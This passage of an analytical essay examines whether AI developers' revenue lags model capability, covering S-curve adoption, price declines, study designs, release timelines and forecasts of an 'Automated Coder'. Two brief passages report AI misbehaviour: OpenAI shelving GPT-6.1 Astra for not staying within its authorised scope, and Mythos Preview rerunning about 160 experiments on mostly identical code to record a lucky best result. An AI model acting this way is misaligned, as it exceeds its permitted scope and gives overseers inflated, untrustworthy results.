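Three growth rates are very little evidence for estimating both the length of a lag and its shape. The date of the bend is also in dispute. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the acceleration in April 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for February or March, because several models without reasoning were already on the faster trend. Moving the bend from September to April would make every estimated lag five months longer.

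Capability may have accelerated smoothly rather than at a sharp bend. Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later scores. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best across the three measures on which progress sped up. On any one measure, though, several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. If progress sped up smoothly, there is no single date from which to count the lag between capability and revenue.

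Customers may not have experienced the acceleration in measured AI capability in September 2024. The measures that sped up mostly test mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and developers can train models on the results. A fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A company that uses AI to draft letters might have noticed no change.

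The number 15 is also a weakness, because the forecasters fitted it to revenue from the same years that the table is meant to explain. With 24 instead of 15, the rule predicts 1.8-fold growth before the bend and 3.8-fold growth after it. Actual growth in 2025 and early 2026 was faster than both, so no lag would make the rule fit.

The rule was also meant to apply to the leading developer, not to two companies combined. The leader's revenue grew about 2.8-fold in 2024 and 3.6-fold in 2025, and it grew at a rate of 7.6-fold in 2026. This is close to what a sudden response after one year would produce, but the acceleration in 2026 came from Anthropic replacing OpenAI as the leader.

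The bend is therefore weak evidence that the average dollar of revenue arrives most of a year or more after the capability it depends on. The much quicker first responses to GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 are consistent with this, because the average includes customers who take years to respond.

### A stack of S-curves

You and Bye describe total revenue as a sum of S-curves. New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills. Each time AI crosses a capability threshold, it may open a new market with its own S-curve. This model doesn't require a fixed lag between a capability gain and the revenue it brings.

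In a hypothetical example, a new capability threshold opens a market at the start of each year. The first market will eventually be worth $10 million a year, and each later one four times as much as the one before. Every market reaches 20 per cent of its eventual revenue by the end of its first year, 60 per cent by the end of its second, 90 per cent by the end of its third and all of it by the end of its fourth.

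| End of year | New threshold every year ($ million) | No new threshold after year 3 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 65 | 65 |
| 4 | 270 | 142 |
| 5 | 1,090 | 194 |

Revenue rises by $51 million in the third year. The newest market supplies $32 million of that, and the other $19 million comes from older capabilities that are still spreading. If capability crosses no further threshold, revenue more than doubles in the fourth year, much as OpenAI's revenue did while GPT-4 had no clear successor. It then grows by 37 per cent in the fifth year and 8 per cent in the sixth.

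In this example, revenue growth depends on both new capability and diffusion. All of the revenue arrives as adoption spreads, but without the new capabilities there would be nothing to adopt. Future growth depends on whether new markets keep opening and how big they are. If frontier AI is one large market with a single S-curve of adoption, better models will only saturate it sooner, and growth will slow however good they become.

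Usage data offer some support for separate waves. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied OpenRouter's records from January 2024 to April 2026. Requests in which the model calls an outside tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, grew from almost none of the platform's tokens to about half. That looks like a new market opening alongside existing ones. These requests' share of spending rose more slowly because the price of their tokens fell. OpenRouter's customers also include unusually many programmers, so the pattern may not represent the wider market.

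### Old capability becomes cheap

Falling prices make it hard for a developer to increase revenue by selling the same capability for years. According to Demirer and colleagues, the price of a token from a model as good as the best of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold by the end of 2025. A developer that sold nothing better would have had to sell about a thousand times as many tokens to keep its revenue the same.

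The average price that customers paid per token hardly changed over the period Demirer and colleagues studied, even though the price of 2023's level of capability collapsed. Customers must therefore have kept moving to better, more expensive models. This is probably the strongest evidence that new capability sustains revenue, but it applies mainly to API customers, since the price of a ChatGPT subscription did not fall in the same way.

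A customer who pays for a new model may be using it for work that older models could already do. Models less than six months old brought in over 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and some of that revenue surely came from such work. A firm that sorts complaints with Claude Opus 5 might get the same results from a model two years older. To separate revenue from new capability from revenue from the spread of old capability, someone would have to rerun a sample of customers' tasks on older models.

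### Why a close fit proves little

Epoch AI fitted steady exponential curves to OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, with R² values of 0.99 and 0.98 respectively, where 1 would be a perfect fit. These close fits don't by themselves show that individual releases hardly matter or that revenue grows through the steady spread of existing capability.

We can't tell from steady exponential revenue growth whether capability improved steadily or in jumps. In the imaginary S-curve example, a steady exponential curve fitted to the five totals in the middle column has an R² above 0.99, even though all the revenue came from five separate jumps in capability. Revenue that responded immediately to steady progress would also follow a steady exponential, as would revenue in the early part of a single S-curve.

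Errors can also be large despite a high R² when revenue has grown enormously. If revenue rises thirtyfold at a fairly even pace, an R² of 0.98 is compatible with typical errors of about 15 per cent. At Anthropic's tenfold annual growth, 15 per cent is about three weeks of growth, so a release could bring forward or delay revenue by that much without spoiling the fit. Anthropic's R² was 0.98 even though its accounts later showed that quarterly growth had fallen by more than half during 2025.

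### A study that could settle it

A convincing study would compare customers' spending before and after each model release. The researchers would need to choose the releases by a fixed rule before looking at revenue, so that Llama 4 was as likely to be included as Opus 4.5. They would also need each customer's daily spending with every developer, so that they did not mistake switching between developers for new demand.

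The most important thing in measuring a new model's effect on revenue is a comparison group. Suppose that customers who can use the model raise their daily spending from $100 to $150 within eight weeks, while similar customers who can't use it go from $100 to $120. The release has then added about $30, since the other $20 would probably have come anyway. Customers who choose a new model on the day it appears are a poor group to study, because they may be growing faster anyway. It would be better to compare customers whose access differs for reasons unrelated to their growth, such as a cloud provider offering the model a month late. Best of all, a developer could give early access to customers picked at random.

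To check for coincidence, the researchers would repeat the calculation for, say, 200 placebo dates with no release nearby. If 60 of those dates also showed a gap of $30 or more, the original gap could easily be due to chance, but if only two did, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Such dates were scarce in 2026, when several developers were releasing models every few weeks.

For the same reason, the researchers could not study each release separately for a whole year. They would have to estimate all the responses together, letting this week's spending depend on the releases in each earlier week, going back perhaps two years. This is possible because releases differ in size and come at irregular intervals, but a precise answer would require dozens of them.

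### What researchers have tried

Most of the data needed to answer this question already exist. OpenRouter gave Borri and colleagues daily records of each anonymous user's token use and spending on each model, covering millions of accounts. They estimate that the platform handles about 2 per cent of the world's AI tokens. Total use rose from 11 billion to 15.6 trillion tokens a week, and they see it as a sign of steady diffusion that this growth was not concentrated around any single release. But that observation is based on total use, which could hide large responses to many releases.

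Borri and colleagues studied share prices around releases by the leading AI developers. They ranked American companies by how closely their shares moved with growth in AI use. Shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7 per cent over five days around a release, compared with about 0.34 per cent a week in weeks without one. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so these results are weak evidence of when customers pay.

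Cursor, which makes a code editor, and the economist Suproteem Sarkar have come closest to measuring how quickly customers respond to better models. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) describes how developers at 500 companies used the editor between July 2025 and March 2026, a period that includes the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Weekly messages per user rose by 44 per cent. At first developers did more work of the same difficulty, and they started giving the models harder tasks only after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, simple messages increased by 22 per cent and complex ones by 68 per cent.

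This is good evidence that a single release can have both quick and slow effects. It is weaker evidence that the new models caused the whole increase, because Cursor's summary mentions no comparison group and the company has an interest in showing its product is useful. Messages are also a poor proxy for revenue. Anthropic's run rate rose about sevenfold over roughly the same months, so most of its growth must have come from new users, longer tasks or customers outside Cursor.

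Two studies of other subjects show that parts of the design work. One of them, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, follows more than 100,000 programmers in a matched event study, which compares people who adopt a tool with similar people who have not. Coding agents that work on their own, together with earlier AI tools, raised the number of code changes by 180 per cent but finished releases by only 30 per cent. The same approach could compare companies' spending on tokens.

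*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) separates the effects of OpenAI's price cuts from those of its new models, which any study of revenue would also have to do. After new models came out, the share of one-star reviews rose and average ratings fell. Price cuts alone seemed to have less effect, which suggests that people who mass-produce fake reviews respond mainly to what models can do. Whether businesses that pay for AI behave the same way is unknown.

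Fradkin's comparison of token use before and after three releases is still the closest thing to a study of demand, but it had no control group of customers. None of this research estimates how much a release adds to a developer's revenue, or when. OpenAI and Anthropic could estimate both from their billing records, but when a customer switched developers, each company would see only the change in that customer's spending on its own products.

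## Does revenue lead or lag the progress that matters for AI timelines?

AI research and engineering is the most important ability for forecasting when AI will transform the economy, because AI systems that could do most of this work might speed up the development of their successors. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic watches for a model that could either replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress by automating research.

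Revenue mostly lags the progress that matters for AI timelines by several months, because developers use their best models internally before selling them. But revenue can reveal useful advances that benchmark scores don't capture, and it helps pay for later models.

### From internal use to published revenue

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and METR tested one in March. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not put the model on general sale, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, for defensive security work.

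Ordinary customers could first buy a similar model on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* explains that Fable 5 is the same as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, except for limits on what users can do. For example, it doesn't respond to prompts about security, biology or chemistry.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
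| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives partners access | 6 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general sale | 15 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns after its suspension | 18 |
| 17 August | The press reports a run rate that covers four weeks of Fable 5 sales | 25 |
| 2 November | Anthropic publishes its third-quarter accounts | 36 |

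The public therefore waited 15 weeks to buy this level of capability and 25 weeks to see a revenue figure that reflected it. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, the best ECI score rises by about 4 points in 15 weeks and nearly 7 in 25. Even the August figure combined revenue from Fable 5 with revenue from every other Claude model. Revenue in April reflected customers' response to Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while Anthropic's staff already had a better model.

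### Why the gap could widen

The most capable models may also be the most dangerous to sell. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* warns that criminals could use models as capable as Mythos Preview to carry out cyberattacks or create dangerous weapons, and says the company developed the Fable models to release such capability more broadly. If safeguards take longer to build with each generation, the time between internal use and sale will grow.

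OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a more extreme case. In late September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. However capable a model is, if it never goes on sale it earns no sales revenue, so there is no lag to measure. Some of Astra's capability may have reached customers in GPT-6.2, which OpenAI was selling by November.

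If a developer pauses training but keeps selling its existing models, customers continue to find uses for them, and revenue catches up with capability. If the developer instead delays releasing a new model but lets its researchers use it, capability moves further ahead of revenue.

Developers may also prefer to use scarce chips themselves. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, has recently doubled about every month. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus makes AI that improves AI the core of the company's business plan and warns that the company will lose to rivals if it fails. A company that believes this has good reason to keep chips for research even when customers would pay for them.

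### Opus 4.5's ordinary scores

The largest revenue surge so far followed Claude Opus 4.5, which set no record on the ECI.

The time horizon was a somewhat better indicator. METR's January 2026 table listed Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes and GPT-5 at 214, so Opus 4.5 could handle tasks about 50 per cent longer at the same success rate. METR later corrected an error that had raised recent models' values by up to a quarter. Even if the full correction applied to Opus 4.5 and none of it to GPT-5, Opus 4.5 would still be ahead, at 256 minutes.

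But a longer horizon was to be expected, because the horizon in the same table had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, it should have grown from 214 minutes to about 500 in the 109 days between the two releases. The later model beat GPT-5 but fell short of this projection, so nobody could have predicted record revenue growth from its horizon.

A practical change that neither measure had made obvious therefore showed up in revenue, but only after eleven weeks. Programmers who used the model probably noticed the improvement much sooner.

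### A target beaten by eight months

Anthropic did not foresee the surge either. It had targeted a run rate of $30 billion for the end of 2026 and got there eight months early, Axios reported. Around the time of its confidential filing, the company told investors to expect more than $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web. The actual figure was $65 billion.

Companies often give investors cautious targets so that they can beat them. The shortage of computing power that spring is better evidence than a beaten target that Anthropic was surprised, because a company that expected such demand would have tried to buy more capacity. Anthropic presumably had access to Opus 4.5 before anyone else, and it could see its own sales every day. If it still underestimated demand that badly, the revenue figures gave insiders as well as outsiders new information about how much customers would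 pay. What customers will pay is only indirect evidence of how well a model can do research.

### When revenue pays for capability

Revenue can also come before progress by helping to cause it. In the loop that You and Bye describe, better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue buys more computing power, and the computing power produces better AI.

The delay depends on where the computing power comes from. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Assuming it then takes three to six months to train and finish a model, staff would start using the model about 15 to 24 months after the contract is signed. For a contract signed in April 2026, that would be between July 2027 and April 2028. Customers might get the model three or four months later, if the delay is similar to the one for Mythos.

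Published contracts are consistent with this. 22V Research reports that the chipmaker Broadcom expects 5 gigawatts of demand from Anthropic in 2027 and 10 in 2028, compared with the 2 gigawatts Anthropic had in total at the start of 2026. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the data-centre company TeraWulf disclosed in July that it would deliver a 401-megawatt site in Kentucky across 2027 and 2028. Renting existing machines, as Anthropic did from SpaceX, could shorten the whole process to well under a year.

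A revenue surge does not lead to an equally large surge in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power is rising fourfold a year, much more slowly than the company's revenue.

Developers can also spend investors' money before revenue arrives. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in November by selling shares, including a private placement, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. That is more than six times its third-quarter revenue. Investors presumably paid so much partly because revenue was growing quickly, so revenue can increase computing budgets by much more than the cash it brings in.

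The loop also depends on growth continuing. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* reports that Anthropic has commitments of $895 billion, $70 billion of it due within twelve months. Digitec calculates that revenue over the next four quarters would total about $200 billion if it kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter. If growth falls well short of that, Anthropic may have to limit its later purchases, and the effect on its models might not appear until 2028.

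### Three ways to date an automated coder

The AI Futures Project uses revenue directly in its forecasts. In August 2026, it estimated when AI would reach a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It used three measures, or anchors, to estimate how capable such a system would have to be.

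The forecasters no longer rely on METR's time horizon as their only anchor because nobody knows what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, and they are not sure that any finite length would. For the revenue anchor, they extend the relationship between ECI scores and the leading developer's revenue until revenue reaches a level they think an Automated Coder would bring.

The anchor with the most weight is coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts uplift at 2 today and expects an Automated Coder at 20. He assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. It therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

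5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

and gives a date of about May 2028.

This result depends heavily on the inputs. Surveys of Anthropic's staff imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for Mythos being above trend, which would shorten the wait to 15 months. But employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them. The AI Futures Project also cites a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought its figures were too low. If the uplift starts at 1.2 and the doubling time stays at five months, the wait would be 33 months.

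One reason the forecasters trust uplift most is that its value at the milestone is clearer. Using their full model's value of 32 instead of 20 moves Kokotajlo's date by less than four months. Guesses about revenue at the milestone can differ much more. If one forecaster thinks an Automated Coder would bring its developer $200 billion a year and another thinks $2 trillion, and revenue grows sixfold a year, their dates differ by about 15 months. Revenue also measures coding ability less directly than uplift does.

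A commenter on an AI Futures Project post objected that capability could keep rising while competition held revenue down. This is a serious problem for the revenue anchor, since several companies now sell models of similar quality. The forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, but the revenue anchor would also wrongly make progress look slow if a developer kept its best model off the market for a year.

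### Do the anchors support one another?

All three anchors gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo saw this as some reason to be somewhat more confident. He wrote that he guessed the parameters before calculating the results. But the forecasters admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. One of them, Eli Lifland, had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift parameters.

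All three anchors also use the same model, so an error in its assumptions about growth in computing power and research would shift every date in the same direction. METR's tasks mostly involve software, uplift measures coding, and coding has driven much of recent revenue growth. If coding ability overstates research ability, all three anchors could therefore mislead about what follows an Automated Coder.

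Agreement between the anchors is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent studies. If each method has a typical error of 12 months, averaging the three would reduce it to about 7 months if the errors were unrelated, but only to about 11 months if the correlation between them were 0.7.

### How much should 45 per cent growth change a forecast?

The leaked October 2026 figures put Anthropic's third-quarter growth at 45 per cent, just below the final 47 per cent. Understanding AI raised two possibilities, continued exponential growth and saturation, and Bayes' rule gives the amount by which that number should change the odds between them.

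Suppose a forecaster initially gives a 60 per cent chance to continued fast progress, meaning that better models keep creating enough new paid work to sustain rapid growth, and a 40 per cent chance to saturation. The second and third columns of the table below give the assumed chance of each growth rate under each hypothesis.

| Quarterly growth | Chance if fast progress continues | Chance under saturation | New confidence in fast progress, short lag | New confidence in fast progress, uncertain lag |
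|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 10% | 50% | 23% | 43% |
| 30–60% | 30% | 40% | 53% | 57% |
| Above 60% | 60% | 10% | 90% | 76% |

If growth is 45 per cent, the forecaster multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the chance of seeing that growth if the hypothesis is true. This gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for fast progress and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for saturation. Confidence in fast progress therefore falls from 60 per cent to 53 per cent (0.18 / 0.34). The fall is small because price cuts or customers moving to OpenAI could hold growth to 45 per cent even while progress continued.

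The last column allows for an uncertain lag. If revenue takes more than a year to respond, third-quarter sales mostly reflect models from 2025 and earlier, so they don't show whether progress is continuing now. The calculation assumes a 50 per cent chance of this long lag. Under a long lag, the three growth bands have chances of 30, 35 and 35 per cent, whichever hypothesis is true. With the uncertain lag included, the forecaster's confidence falls only to 57 per cent.

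An uncertain lag makes both fast and slow revenue growth weaker evidence. Quarterly growth below 30 per cent would have cut confidence to 23 per cent with a short lag, but only to 43 per cent with an uncertain one. The conclusion also depends on which revenue figure is used. Anthropic's October growth of 14 per cent a month equals about 48 per cent a quarter, which is in the middle band. The 8 per cent monthly growth estimated for Anthropic and OpenAI together equals about 26 per cent a quarter, which would be evidence for saturation if it lasted.

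### Does income from coding reveal research ability?

Sceptics can accept everything that revenue shows about coding and still doubt that it says much about research. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job. METR (2026) uses a simple economic model to estimate how much more research someone produces when AI helps only with the code:

U = M^β

Here M is how many times more code the researcher produces, β is the share of time spent on coding, and U is how many times more research results. If researchers spend half their time coding and produce eight times as much code, they produce about 2.8 times as much research. If they spend a quarter of their time coding, they produce about 1.7 times as much. Both figures assume that AI helps only with coding, which METR calls pessimistic. But if a customer's token use rises in proportion to its code output, the developer's revenue from that customer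 rises eightfold in both cases, more than the research output does.

Anthropic's own tests give the sceptics further support. The table shows four of the AI research tasks that the company set its models.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a low-level chip program faster | 252 times | 190 times | 399 times |
| Make language-model training faster | 17 times | 34 times | 52 times |
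| Forecast a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
| Write a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% |

Opus 4.6 did clearly better than Opus 4.5 on only one of the four tests, although it reached a 427-fold speedup on the chip program with experimental software. Yet Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the three months after Opus 4.6's release. Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.5 in every test, but it was not on general sale. On this small set of tests, research ability and revenue rose at different times. Anthropic warns that recent models have outgrown the tests, so the tests are a poor guide to how close a model is to replacing researchers.

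Some of Mythos Preview's failures would matter more in research than in ordinary programming. In one case, after it had finished making a program faster, it ran about 160 more experiments, most on identical code, to find a lucky measurement it could record as a new best. Businesses can often check code with automatic tests, but research results are harder to check, and researchers who trust a false one may build on it for months.

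Anthropic also found little sign that AI had produced the jump in capability. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes the company's conclusion that it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research. Staff claimed some large research successes for Mythos Preview in its first weeks of internal use, but those claims did not hold up. Customer demand for Anthropic's coding models was strong, but the models had apparently not yet transformed the company's own research.

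Better coding does remove some of the work that slows research down, which limits the sceptics' case. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. Public records of the code behind OpenAI's Codex suggest that AI has sped up its engineers too, but Epoch AI cautions that these records are not causal evidence, because nobody knows how long the same work would have taken without AI.

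AI may also become able to do the rest of a researcher's job. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas to pursue. The test covered only tasks with verifiable answers. In April, before that result, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, but it was less confident in its conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model.
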